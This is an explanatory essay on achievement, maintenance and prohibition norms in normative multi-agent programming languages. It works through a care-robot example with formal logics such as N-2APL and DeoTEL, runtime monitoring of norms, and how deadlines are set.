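# Achievement and Maintenance Norms in Normative Multi-Agent Programming Languages

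## Norms, BDI agents and the running example

Normative multi-agent programming languages let a designer write rules of conduct for software agents as explicit parts of a program. An agent is a program, sometimes with a robot's body, that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. A norm is a rule that specifies what an agent must do, must keep true or must not do under a stated condition. An achievement norm obliges an agent to make a condition true at least once before a deadline, as when a courier must deliver a parcel by Friday. A maintenance norm obliges an agent to keep a condition true throughout a period, as when a museum must keep its storeroom dry all year.

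A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment. Its designer often has little control over the individual agents. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, starts from agents that are autonomous, meaning that each pursues its own objectives, and heterogeneous, meaning that outsiders may not know how they work inside. A designer who cannot see inside the agents can still use norms to regulate their visible behaviour. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) applies the same reasoning to teams of human programmers and AI agents. It proposes to secure compliance by introducing norms that guide the agents' decisions, rather than programming correct behaviour into each one. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) argues that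 existing software checks a building's design against the regulations once, before construction, whereas agents that make decisions in the building every day need continuous checks on their behaviour.

Take a care robot in a small residential home with three residents, Ann, Ben and Cora. The home has given the robot four norms.

- H1: bring a resident the medicine they have requested within 20 minutes.
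- H2: keep the hallway clear until 22:00.
- H3: keep some resident company once a day. The norm leaves the resident, the time and the manner open.
- P1: never enter an occupied bathroom.

H1 and H3 are achievement norms, and H2 is a maintenance norm. All three are also helping norms because each requires the robot to benefit someone. Latitude is the choice a norm leaves to the agent that must follow it, and H3 gives the robot far more latitude than H1 does. P1 is a prohibition, which is a norm against a state or an action. Some languages treat a prohibition as a maintenance norm worded differently, while others treat it as a separate kind of norm.

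### The parts of a norm

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, write a conditional obligation as a tuple:

⟨c, O(ι, o), d, s⟩

Here c is the condition, ι the addressee, o the content, d the deadline and s the sanction for a violation. If c holds in the current state of the environment, agent ι must bring about a state in which o is true before d. Otherwise, the system changes the environment by s. In their example, from academic conferences, once the collection of reviews has begun and a reviewer has a paper to review, the reviewer must return the review before the notification phase starts or be blacklisted. A conditional prohibition has the same form, with F for "forbidden" in place of O.

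For Ann and some medicine m, H1 looks like this, with an incident report as a stand-in for whatever sanction the home prefers:

⟨requested(Ann, m), O(robot, has(Ann, m)), 20 minutes after the request, incident report⟩

Some norms leave a slot empty or incomplete. H2, as written, has no condition. In the first chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013), Balke, da Costa Pereira and colleagues note that one can treat such norms as conditionals with an empty "if" part. H3's content is incomplete because it has "some resident" in place of a name.

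H1 requires nothing of the robot until someone makes a request. When Ann asks for a painkiller at 15:00, H1 produces a specific obligation, called a detached norm: Ann must have the painkiller by 15:20. If Ben asks for his tablets at 15:05, H1 produces a second detached norm, with a deadline of 15:25. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, call this step factual detachment and define it as inferring a concrete obligation from a conditional norm once the relevant facts hold.

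In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, the system's designer specifies conditional norms such as H1 directly, as separate items, rather than as ordinary "if … then" statements of classical logic. They explain that a classical conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. On a day when Ann requests nothing, the sentence "if Ann requests medicine, the robot must lock her door" would therefore be true, and the home would have an absurd norm. An axiom of their logic lets one infer "ω is obligatory" from "ω is obligatory given φ" and φ. In an extended version of the logic, φ may also concern what an agent believes, which will matter for P1.

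Alechina, Logan and Dastani's survey opens Villata's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a journal issue with the same title as the earlier book. In their account, a detached norm persists until the agent obeys or violates it, even if the original condition stops holding. The robot therefore still owes Ann her painkiller after she has changed her mind, unless the home writes the norm so that it can be cancelled. The agent obeys a detached obligation if its content becomes true before the deadline, and violates it if the deadline comes first.

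A snapshot of the home is not enough to determine whether the norm has been violated. Suppose Ann has no painkiller at 15:21. This is a violation if she asked for one at 15:00, but not if she asked at 15:10. The survey therefore evaluates conditional norms on traces, where a trace is the complete sequence of states that the system passes through in one run.

### Sanctioning and regimentation

In the design of Alechina and colleagues, a program outside the agents, called the "organisation", enforces the norms by repeating a control cycle. It monitors what the agents do, evaluates the effects on the environment, determines which norms are now in force, checks for violations, and imposes sanctions. It also sends each detached norm to the agent concerned. The organisation imposes one sanction for a missed obligation and a new sanction each time an agent violates a prohibition.

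Dastani and colleagues show the machinery at work in a simulated train station. Their program keeps a list of plain facts, such as whether the passenger is on the platform and whether the passenger has a ticket. "Counts-as" rules turn plain facts into verdicts: being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation. Sanction rules run the other way, from a verdict to a new plain fact, in this case a fine of 10 euros. After each action by the passenger the system updates the facts, applies the counts-as rules to them, and then applies the sanction rules to the verdicts. (Logicians call rules of the counts-as type constitutive and norms such as H1 regulative, a distinction that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) sets out.)

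The same program treats being on the train without a ticket differently. This leads to a special violation mark, which the semantics of the language guarantees never becomes true, so boarding does not happen if it would produce the mark. This is regimentation, which makes a violation impossible instead of punishing it. Dastani and colleagues compare regimentation to the gates at a station and sanctioning to fines for people caught without a ticket.

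Regimentation takes away much of the agent's autonomy, including the freedom to break a minor rule for a good reason. Sanctioning preserves that freedom, but it works only where the system can observe the violation. According to the survey in Villata's collection, designers can regiment a norm inside the agent, by building it into the agent's decision making, or outside the agent, by blocking forbidden actions or undoing their effects. Undoing is of little use for P1, because once the robot has entered while Cora is in the bath, backing out does not restore her privacy.

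In Andrighetto and colleagues' volume, Balke and her co-authors point out that the environment can often rule out a forbidden action but cannot rule out a failure to act, because that would mean forcing an autonomous agent to do something. This difference divides the robot's four norms. For example, a door that locks the robot out whenever someone is in the bathroom would regiment P1, but no such mechanism can make the robot fetch a painkiller. Obligations to act are usually enforced through incentives and deterrents instead.

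A deterrent affects only an agent whose program takes it into account. Alechina and colleagues call an agent norm-aware if it can deliberate on its goals, norms and sanctions before it decides which plan to carry out. The programmer gives each goal and each sanction a priority, a rank used to determine which one gives way when the agent cannot satisfy them all, and an obligation takes its priority from the sanction for missing it. A norm-aware agent may then violate a norm on purpose and accept the penalty, like a reviewer who lets a deadline pass because of a family emergency. Agents in the train-station language need not be able to reason about norms. The norm-aware design seems the better fit for a care robot. The robot learns nothing from a fine, but if the programmer ranks a late painkiller as worse than a missed chat, its program can use that ranking to choose what to drop on a busy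 afternoon.

### One reasoning cycle of a BDI agent

Most of the languages in this field program agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work on practical reasoning. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan divide practical reasoning into two steps, deciding what state of affairs to bring about and deciding how to do so. Beliefs are the agent's stored information about its environment and itself. Desires, which programmers usually call goals, are states that the agent is to bring about or maintain. An intention is a course of action the agent has committed to, in practice a stack of partly completed plans.

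A developer normally writes the agent's plans in advance and stores them in a library. *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020) describes each plan as having a head and a body. The head contains a trigger, the kind of event the plan responds to, and a context condition, which must be true for the plan to make sense. The body contains actions, tests and subgoals, and other plans handle the subgoals.

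De Silva and his co-authors simplify the interpreter, the program that runs the agent, to a loop that updates events, updates beliefs, selects plans and executes a step. When Ann asks for her painkiller at 15:00, one pass through the loop might go as follows.

1. The robot updates its beliefs. It adds Ann's request to what it already has on record, for instance that it is in the kitchen and that the medicine cabinet is stocked.
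2. It considers its goals. The detached obligation has arrived as an event, and in the language of Alechina and colleagues it becomes a goal with a deadline: Ann has her painkiller by 15:20. That goal joins any others that the robot is pursuing.
3. It selects a plan. Suppose that the library holds two plans for delivering medicine, one that fetches it from the cabinet and one that calls the night nurse. Both are relevant, because their triggers match the goal. Only the first is applicable, because the context condition of the second requires a nurse on duty and there is none in the afternoon. The robot adopts the cabinet plan as a new intention.
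4. It executes one step of that plan and sets off for the cabinet.

Then the loop starts again. Since the robot carries out only a step or so per pass, it can respond to Ben's request at 15:05 while still working on Ann's. If opening the cabinet is a subgoal, the robot picks a plan for it on a later pass and puts that plan on top of the stack.

Nothing in this loop is specifically about norms. De Silva and his co-authors leave architectures with obligations out of their survey because they do not consider obligations part of Bratman's original concept. The care robot's programmer has to add H1, H2, H3 and P1 as goals, beliefs, or a filter on the choice of plans.

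### What makes the four norms hard to program

Robots of this kind exist as prototypes. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one from the ALMI project, a mobile robot that has an arm and supports a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Its norms are timed rules with exceptions. One of them requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes if the user is on the floor. Several of the difficulties the paper reports also apply to Ann, Ben and Cora.

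Timing makes H1 harder to meet than it looks. In one candidate design for ALMI, the engineers had inadvertently given finishing the current task priority over emergencies. An automatic checker produced a trace in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon that errand and two more to place the call, so it misses the four-minute limit. The care robot runs the same risk whenever a request arrives during another task. One request can also delay another. If a delivery takes 12 minutes and Ben asks one minute after Ann, serving them one after the other gets Ben his tablets at 15:24, three minutes late, although either delivery alone would have been comfortably on time. To predict such delays, the robot must know how long its plans take. Alechina and colleagues assume that each plan has a fixed duration, known in advance, which is optimistic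 for a robot working in a hallway that three elderly people use.

H2 is awkward because the robot never finishes it. In languages where an achievement goal describes a state, the agent drops the goal as soon as it believes that the state holds. A robot with "the hallway is clear" as such a goal would drop it on seeing a clear hallway and not return to it that day. De Silva and colleagues describe maintenance goals, which stay in place and trigger a plan either when the condition fails or when a warning sign shows that it soon will. Their example is a battery that must stay charged, where the warning is a charge level below 20%. A battery runs down gradually and has a gauge, but Ben can leave his walking frame across the hallway in two seconds, with no warning. If he does this while the robot is in Cora's room, the robot can break H2 without having done anything.

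H3 has nearly the opposite problem, because almost anything satisfies it and so nothing in particular triggers it. A BDI agent selects plans in response to events, and no event during the day signals that it is time for company. The robot could correctly postpone H3 on every pass through its loop until all three residents are asleep. ALMI's mealtime rule shows how easily this happens. The robot must tell the user about the meal within 10 minutes unless the user is occupied, in which case it must remind the user later, but the rule sets no limit on "later". H3 also doesn't specify whom to visit. A robot that sits with Ann every day because her room is nearest to the charging station complies fully with H3, even if it never visits Cora.

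P1 is absolute, but it depends on whether a room is occupied. The robot can't observe this directly and has only a belief based on a door sensor or an unanswered knock. Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish the decision that minimises violations according to the agent's beliefs from the one that minimises them according to the facts, and the two coincide only under certain conditions. If the sensor is faulty, the robot can believe it is complying with P1 and still walk in on Cora.

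P1 can also conflict with other norms, for instance when Ben requests his tablets from inside the bathroom. Calinescu and colleagues found a conflict of this kind between two of ALMI's rules. The robot must not call emergency support for four minutes after a fallen user refuses help, but it must call within two minutes if the smoke alarm goes off. If the alarm sounds a minute after the refusal, the robot cannot obey both rules.

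Their other finding is more worrying for P1. As first written, the rule about falls barred the robot from calling for help until the user assented. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule prevented the robot from calling for help for the people who needed it most. They repaired the rule by applying the ban only to responsive users, which meant the robot also had to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and check for a response. Silence behind the bathroom door is ambiguous in the same way. Either the room is empty and the robot may go in, or Cora is lying on the floor and P1, read literally, forbids the robot to enter.

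## Telling norms to bring about a state from norms to preserve one

The wording of a norm does not reliably show whether it is an achievement norm or a maintenance norm. H2 requires the robot to keep the hallway clear and H3 requires it to keep a resident company, but H2 is a maintenance norm and H3 is an achievement norm. It is safer to classify a norm by which traces fulfil it and which violate it.

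### Three kinds of obligation on a trace

Some of the clearest definitions come from work on checking companies' procedures against regulations. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) attaches two sets to each step k of a trace t. State(t, k) contains what is true after that step, and Force(t, k) contains the obligations in force at that step. Suppose an obligation o is in force from step n to step m.

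- If o is a punctual obligation, n and m are the same step, and the agent violates o if o ∉ State(t, n), that is, if o is not among the things true at that step.
- If o is an achievement obligation, the agent violates it if o ∉ State(t, k) for every k from n to m.
- If o is a maintenance obligation, the agent violates it if o ∉ State(t, k) for some k from n to m.

Achievement and maintenance obligations differ only in whether the condition must hold at some step of the period or at every step. When the period is a single step, both become the same punctual obligation.

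Governatori takes his examples from Australian law. A telephone company must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by phone, which is a punctual obligation. If the complaint comes by email, the company has two working days to acknowledge it, so the duty is an achievement obligation. While the company investigates a complaint about a disputed amount, it must not take credit action over that amount, which is a maintenance obligation.

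For an achievement obligation, the designer must also decide whether early fulfilment counts. Governatori calls an obligation preemptive if the agent can fulfil it before it comes into force. The email rule is non-preemptive because nobody can acknowledge an email before receiving it. A rule on moving physical currency is preemptive if people can file the required report at any time before the money moves. In the earlier tuple, the content of H1 was has(Ann, m). If Ann still has a tablet left over from the morning, that condition is already true when she asks for another, and the robot fulfils H1 without delivering anything. If the home wants a new delivery each time, the content should name the request, for instance delivered(request 17).

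The deadline also has a different effect in each kind of norm. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) compares a customer who must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice with one who must keep a positive bank balance for 30 days after opening an account. The first customer commits a violation if the deadline arrives without a payment. The second can commit a violation only before the deadline, which ends the obligation.

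Whether a norm still applies at the deadline itself is a matter of convention. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, define an obligation by a requirement, a trigger and a deadline. Their definition lets an agent fulfil an achievement obligation in the state where the deadline arrives, and a maintenance obligation covers that state too. Under this convention, Ann's painkiller is on time at exactly 15:20, and a walking frame in the hallway at exactly 22:00 violates H2. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes an older logic by Broersen and colleagues that also counts achievement at the deadline as on time.

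Colombo Tosatto and his co-authors also prove a small result about triggers that fire twice before one deadline. For a maintenance obligation, only the period that starts at the first trigger needs checking, because it contains the other period. For an achievement obligation, only the period that starts at the second trigger needs checking, because whatever satisfies the requirement there also satisfies it in the longer period. Checking one period saves work, but the result for achievement obligations can surprise a designer. Suppose the robot must report any fall to the nurse before the evening handover, and Ben falls at 14:00 and again at 16:00. If the norm's content is simply "the robot has reported a fall", one report at 17:00 discharges both obligations.

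### The repeater in DeoTEL

Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, turn these ideas into a logic called DeoTEL. It builds on answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver computes the situations that fit them. The formulas below use these symbols:

- l is the condition that the norm is about, and δ (delta) is the deadline.
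- O l reads "l is obligatory", and F l reads "l is forbidden".
- ∼l reads "l is false", and it needs positive evidence. ¬l is weaker and reads "there is no evidence for l".
- ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or", and → is "if … then".
- □ reads "in every state from now on".
- ○̂ reads "in the next state, if there is one".
- := reads "means, by definition".

Soldà and colleagues reject writing an achievement norm by putting a whole temporal statement inside the obligation, as in "it is obligatory that (Ann pays by the end of January)". Anyone who pays by the end of January has also paid by the end of February and by the end of March. Under this design, Ann would therefore also fulfill obligations to pay by those later dates, even though nobody had imposed them, and a count of fulfilled or violated obligations would be meaningless.

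Their alternative applies O only to simple conditions and controls how long the obligation lasts with a device called a repeater, written Rep_S(α). A repeater works like a switch that is on or off in each state. The formula α holds whenever the switch is on, and S is the set of conditions that turn it off. Two axioms govern it:

□(Rep_S(α) → α)

□(¬○̂∼Rep_S(α) ∧ Rep_S(α) ∧ ¬⋁S → ○̂Rep_S(α))

The first line means "in every state, if the repeater is on, then α holds". In the second, ⋁S means "at least one of the conditions in S holds", so the line means "in every state, if the repeater is on, no stopping condition holds, and nothing cancels the repeater in the next state, then the repeater is on in the next state".

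The two kinds of norm are then one line each:

M_δ(l) := Rep_{δ}(O l)

A_δ(l) := Rep_{δ, l}((δ ∨ l) → O l)

One formalization defines maintaining l until δ as repeating "l is obligatory" until δ holds, so a maintenance norm is a series of punctual obligations, one per state. It defines achieving l by δ as repeating "if δ or l holds, then l is obligatory" until δ or l holds.

The conditional inside A makes l obligatory only once l is true or the deadline δ has arrived, so that the norm produces exactly one verdict. As long as neither δ nor l holds, the conditional has no effect and the robot can do other things. In the first state where one of them holds, O l appears, and the repeater then switches off. Soldà and colleagues define fulfilment as O l ∧ l and violation as O l ∧ ∼l, so the robot has fulfilled the norm if l is true in that state and violated it if the deadline has come and l is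 false.

In this example, l means "the hallway is clear", and the robot checks it every five minutes from 21:40. Ben's walking frame blocks the hallway at first. The robot has moved it by 21:50, Ben has put it back by 21:55, and at 22:00 it is gone again. The example compares H2, "keep the hallway clear until 22:00", with an achievement norm on the same condition, "clear the hallway by 22:00".

| | State 0 (21:40) | State 1 (21:45) | State 2 (21:50) | State 3 (21:55) | State 4 (22:00) |
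|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l (hallway clear) | false | false | true | false | true |
| δ (deadline) | false | false | false | false | true |
| Achievement norm | no verdict | no verdict | fulfilment | ended | ended |
| Maintenance norm | violation | violation | fulfilment | violation | fulfilment |

The achievement norm stays in force through states 0 and 1, neither fulfilled nor violated. At state 2 the hallway is clear, so O l appears, the robot fulfils it, and the norm ends. Ben's frame at state 3 therefore does not affect it. If the hallway had been blocked in all five states, the robot would have violated the norm once, at state 4. Under the maintenance norm, O l holds in all five states, and the robot violates it at states 0, 1 and 3. The repeater continues after a violation, whereas Soldà and colleagues point out that in one earlier system it does not.

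If the home only needs the hallway to be clear when the night nurse arrives at 22:00, it needs a punctual obligation at that time. The achievement norm allows a blocked hallway at 22:00 as long as it was clear at 21:50, and the maintenance norm forbids obstacles at times when nobody minds them.

The repeater also lets the home cancel H1's detached norm when Ann withdraws her request for a painkiller. The programmer can add the rule □(withdrawn → ∼A_δ(l)), where l now stands for the delivery to Ann. When she withdraws, the rule cancels the repeater, so the obligation does not carry over.

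DeoTEL and Governatori's definitions differ when information is missing. For Governatori, a step violates a maintenance obligation if o is absent from the set of things true at that step. DeoTEL requires ∼l, which is evidence that l is false. If the hallway camera fails for five minutes, Governatori's test reports a violation of H2, while DeoTEL reports neither a violation nor a fulfilment. A household that wants someone to repair the camera may prefer Governatori's stricter test.

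Soldà and colleagues test the logic on quarantine rules that include all three kinds of obligation. A person who tests positive must stay in quarantine until a negative test (maintenance). A person who tests positive while in quarantine must report the quarantine before the negative test (achievement). Anyone who is breaking quarantine must not report being in it (punctual). Someone who delays the report until the last moment and is out of the house then is both obliged to report and forbidden to. Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, treats this as a contradiction. DeoTEL accepts it as long as the trace records whether the person reports, because the trace then shows which of the two norms the person has broken.

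Deciding whether a DeoTEL specification has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the length of the specification. Soldà and colleagues identify a fragment in which no rule derives a fact about the present from a fact about the future, no rule has alternative conclusions, and no chain of rules lets a fact support itself. For this fragment the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially, and the program can be translated into ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL) without a large increase in size. The fragment covers every example in their paper, so a handful of norms like the home's would probably fit too. They prove that existing solvers can handle translated DeoTEL programs, but leave their own implementation and systems with several agents to future work.

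Whether LTL, the standard logic of "always", "eventually" and "until", can express norms without deontic symbols is disputed. Governatori argued in 2015 that it is unsuitable for real norms. In his example, collecting personal information without a court's authorisation is forbidden, but destroying the data before anyone accesses it excuses the offence. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless collecting personal information is permitted. He produced a run that satisfies his LTL version of these rules even though someone collects medical data illegally. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the problem is his translation of "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They give three LTL formulas, and every possible run satisfies exactly one of them. The first describes fully compliant runs, the second describes runs in which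 destruction makes up for every illegal collection, and the third describes violating runs.

Their reply works for sorting runs, but each of their formulas gives one verdict for a whole run, whereas repeaters give a verdict in each state. The home needs a verdict in each state to detect when the hallway was blocked.

### What a finite run can show

A monitor observes only the part of the robot's run that has already happened. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a beginning of a run definitive for a property if every possible continuation gives the same answer. A monitor for "eventually, a good state is reached" can stop and report yes at the first good state, and a monitor for "the bad state is never reached" can stop and report no at the first bad state. Until then the verdict is "?", which Amjad and colleagues treat as the absence of an answer,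 not as a third truth value.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the standard names, safety and co-safety. In a safety property, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that guarantees the violation, however the run continues. In a co-safety property, every run that satisfies the property has a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction. "Always p" is only a safety property, and "eventually p" is only a co-safety property. A maintenance norm with no end date has the form "always p", so one blocked hallway proves a violation, but no finite run can prove compliance. An achievement norm with no deadline has the form "eventually p". If the robot has not brought Ann her painkiller after a week, it might still bring it the next day, so no finite run can prove a violation.

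A time limit changes the picture, and so does moving from one detached norm to the general rule behind it:

| Norm | Can a finite run prove compliance? | Can it prove a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the hallway clear, with no end | no | yes |
| Keep the hallway clear until 22:00 | yes, at 22:00 | yes |
| Bring Ann this painkiller, with no deadline | yes | no |
| Bring Ann this painkiller by 15:20 | yes | yes, at 15:20 |
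| Meet every request eventually | no | no |
| Meet every request within 20 minutes | no | yes |

The fifth row is the worst case. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) uses "every request is eventually granted" as its example of a property that is futile to monitor. Every finite run can still go on to satisfy or violate the property, so the monitor outputs "?" forever. Adding the 20-minute limit lets a monitor detect when the robot breaks the rule, which is one reason to give achievement norms deadlines.

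A combination of conditions can have a definite verdict even when the verdict on each one is still open. Amjad and colleagues give the example "eventually a, or eventually not a". Before the run starts, each half on its own gets a "?", but the whole is certainly true. Norms can also be certain to fail in combination. If one norm requires a clear hallway at 22:00 and another requires the laundry trolley to stand there at 22:00, each is still open at noon, but they cannot both be met. A monitor that checks the norms separately will not detect this until the evening.

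A log may also end before a norm's deadline. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues avoid undecided cases by assuming that the last state of every trace satisfies the deadline, which is reasonable for the complete business process executions they study. If a robot's battery dies at 15:10, however, this assumption makes Ann's 15:20 painkiller a violation with ten minutes left. It would also count H2 as fulfilled for the day if the hallway had been clear until then. DeoTEL treats the painkiller norm more cautiously, since O l never appears and the trace contains neither a fulfilment nor a violation.

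Even for a maintenance norm, one bad state proves a violation only if the monitor can detect that the state is bad. Bollig's monitors may observe only some of the facts, and they give a definite verdict only when it holds for every run compatible with their observations. There is presumably no camera in the home's bathroom. If the robot goes in while Cora is silently in the bath, a monitor that observes only the corridor can't rule out that the room was empty, so its verdict on P1 stays at "?". The verdict could later change to a violation, for instance if Cora comes out and nobody else has gone in since the robot did.

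### Whether a prohibition is a maintenance norm

P1 forbids something at every moment. Governatori treats such a prohibition as a duty to maintain the opposite. He notes that legal theory typically takes the prohibition of A to be the obligation of not-A, so he defines no separate tests for prohibitions. He gives the ban on credit action as an example of a maintenance obligation that implements a prohibition. Governatori and colleagues describe prohibitions as "a large class of maintenance obligations".

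In DeoTEL the equivalence follows from the meaning of the symbols, because F l and O ∼l are true in the same circumstances. If the home forbids a blocked hallway in every state until 22:00, the robot gets the same obligations and verdicts as if it had to maintain an unblocked one. The period still matters, since the quarantine rule against reporting applies only in states where someone is breaking quarantine, and is a punctual obligation in each of them.

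The equivalence does not hold in languages where a prohibition covers only what the agent itself brings about, such as N-2APL, the norm-aware language of Alechina and colleagues. In N-2APL, a prohibition forbids an agent to *establish* a state in which p is true. A plan π violates the prohibition if and only if p ∈ effects(π), where effects(π) is the set of changes that the plan's external actions make to the environment.

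Suppose the home writes H2 as a prohibition of this kind, with "the hallway is blocked" as p. At 21:40 Ben leaves his walking frame across the hallway. None of the robot's plans has a blocked hallway among its effects, so the robot can drive around the frame all evening without violating the prohibition. If H2 is a maintenance norm instead, the robot is in violation as soon as the frame blocks the hallway, and the violations continue until someone moves it. Residents can trip over the frame no matter who left it there, so H2 should be a maintenance norm.

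Logicians who study agency have terms for this difference. In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2026) distinguish "it ought to be the case for agent i that φ" from the stronger "agent i ought to see to it that φ" (STIT is short for "seeing to it that"). They also list ten readings of the principle that ought implies can. One requires only that a violation be possible, which allows for violations that come from outside the agent, such as Ben's frame or a gust of wind shutting a window that someone ought to have open.

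Another reading on their list requires the agent to have a choice that guarantees the obligatory state. The robot has no such choice, because it cannot stop Ben from leaving his frame where he likes. Under this reading, H2 cannot oblige the robot to keep the hallway clear at every moment. The home could still oblige the robot to remove obstacles promptly, which is a norm about restoring a lost state.

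Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, make responsibility part of the definition of a violation. Their logic has one operator for violating a norm by acting and another for violating it by failing to act. The robot violates H2 by acting if it parks itself across the hallway. Leaving Ben's frame there can only be a violation by omission, which under their definition occurs when a deadline passes. H2 sets no deadline for moving an obstacle, so it would need one before leaving the frame there could count as a violation by the robot.

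### Four questions for classifying a norm

Governatori's classification suggests the first three of the following questions, and the case of Ben's walking frame suggests the fourth.

1. Does the norm apply at a single moment or over a period?
2. If it applies over a period, is one good state enough, or must every state be good?
3. If one good state is enough, does a good state from before the period count?
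4. Does it matter who brings the state about?

| | H1 (medicine) | H2 (hallway) | H3 (company) | P1 (bathroom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | 20 minutes from each request | until 22:00 | each day | always |
| One good state or all | one | all | one | all |
| Early fulfilment | no | does not arise | no | does not arise |
| Who brings it about | anyone | anyone | the robot | the robot |
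| Kind | achievement | maintenance | achievement | prohibition on the robot's own actions |

Under H1, if a nurse has already given Ann her painkiller, the robot should treat the norm as fulfilled, because a second delivery could mean a double dose. H3, by contrast, requires the robot to provide company itself, so a visit from Ann's daughter does not fulfil it. Its content therefore has to be "the robot has kept a resident company" and not "a resident has had company". H3 also does not specify how long a visit lasts. If the home wants half an hour, the robot must stay with someone for thirty minutes without a break at least once a day, which places a small maintenance condition inside an achievement norm.

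P1 depends most on its exact verb. Suppose the robot is mopping an empty bathroom when Cora walks in. If P1 is a maintenance norm on the state "the robot is not in an occupied bathroom", the robot violates it as soon as she enters, although it has done nothing wrong. If P1 forbids only entering, the robot has complied, but P1 does not require it to leave. The home can keep P1 as a ban on entering and add an achievement norm that requires the robot to be out within 30 seconds when someone comes into a bathroom where it is working.

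## Setting deadlines, counting violations and requiring repair

Once H1 is classified as an achievement norm and H2 as a maintenance norm, the home must decide what H1's deadline is, whether the robot still owes Ann a painkiller that is late, how heavily to penalize a blocked hallway, and whether the robot can make up for it by clearing the hallway quickly.

### Clock times and events as deadlines

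If an achievement norm has no deadline, no finite run can prove that it was violated. Broersen, in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, concludes that such a norm is hardly an obligation. For example, people who ought to stop smoking, but not by any particular date, can always claim they will stop later, so the obligation has no influence on what they do today.

Broersen considers the objection that a duty can be violated even if it has no deadline. For example, a borrower who must return a library book some day violates that duty by burning the book. Broersen replies that this applies only to some duties, because a smoker who must stop some day cannot destroy their own ability to stop. It is also contrived to read "return the book some day" as only a ban on destroying the book. Without a deadline, H1 would at most forbid the robot to make delivery impossible, for instance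 by throwing away the last painkiller.

A deadline can be a clock time or an event. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) contrasts a customer who must pay within 10 days of the invoice with a seller who must hand over the receipt before the buyer leaves the store. Event deadlines are useful when nobody knows the time in advance, as when someone must finish work before dinner.

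The risk with an event is that the agent may control it. Broersen's example is the Dutch traffic rule that drivers must indicate before they turn off. A driver who never turns off never has to indicate. Broersen writes such a norm as

O_A(ρ ≤ δ : ξ_A)

Here A is a group of agents, ρ is what they must achieve, δ is the event, and ξ_A is something bad for them. The obligation holds if A has no strategy that brings about δ, avoids ρ up to and including that moment, and escapes ξ_A. Broersen calls this a temporal order obligation and reserves the word "deadline" for cases where A cannot put off δ forever.

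This freedom does no harm in the traffic rule, but it could in H1. If the robot had to bring Ann's painkiller "before returning to the charging station", it could comply by staying away from the station for as long as its battery lasted. "Before Ann goes to bed" is safer because the robot does not decide when she goes to bed, but she may be in pain until then. A deadline set by the clock always arrives, and the robot cannot delay it.

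### Deadlines that shift

Most clock deadlines are relative. H1, for example, allows 20 minutes from the request. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk write such a norm as a triple (c, φ, ttf), where c is the trigger, φ is the state to achieve and ttf is the "time to fulfil". If c holds at time t and φ does not yet hold, the agent must achieve φ by t + ttf.

A difficulty arises when c holds more than once before the agent has achieved φ. Suppose that everyone must leave a building within 10 minutes if the alarm rings. The alarm keeps ringing, so c holds at every moment. If each moment set a new deadline in place of the old one, people would always have 10 minutes left. Now suppose that a loudspeaker announcement tells everyone to leave within 10 minutes, and is repeated two minutes later. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk argue that in this case the repetition does postpone the deadline by two minutes.

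The two cases have the same trigger, content and time limit on paper, so the designer must supply the difference separately. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk add two relations between norms:

- n **blocks** n′ if n′ cannot create an obligation while an obligation from n is in force.
- n **cancels** n′ if applying n removes any obligation that n′ created earlier.

A norm can block or cancel itself. The alarm norm blocks itself, so only the first ring sets a deadline. The loudspeaker norm cancels itself, so each announcement sets a new deadline that replaces the previous one. If both relations apply, blocking takes precedence.

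H1 needs the same decision. Suppose Ann asks for a painkiller at 15:00 and, still waiting, asks again at 15:10.

| The home's choice | Deadlines in force after 15:10 |
|---|---|
| H1 blocks itself | 15:20 |
| H1 cancels itself | 15:30 |
| Neither | 15:20 and 15:30 |

Cancelling would be counterproductive here, because the robot could take longer each time Ann repeated her request. Blocking is the better choice, but the home must apply it separately to each resident and medicine. If H1 were a single norm for the whole home, Ann's request at 15:00 would block Ben's at 15:05, and the robot would have no obligation to Ben.

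Some of these problems disappear if the trigger is an event. "The alarm starts ringing" is true only once, whereas "the alarm is ringing" stays true. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk still allow triggers that describe states because these are more general. A designer who uses a state as a trigger has to think about blocking.

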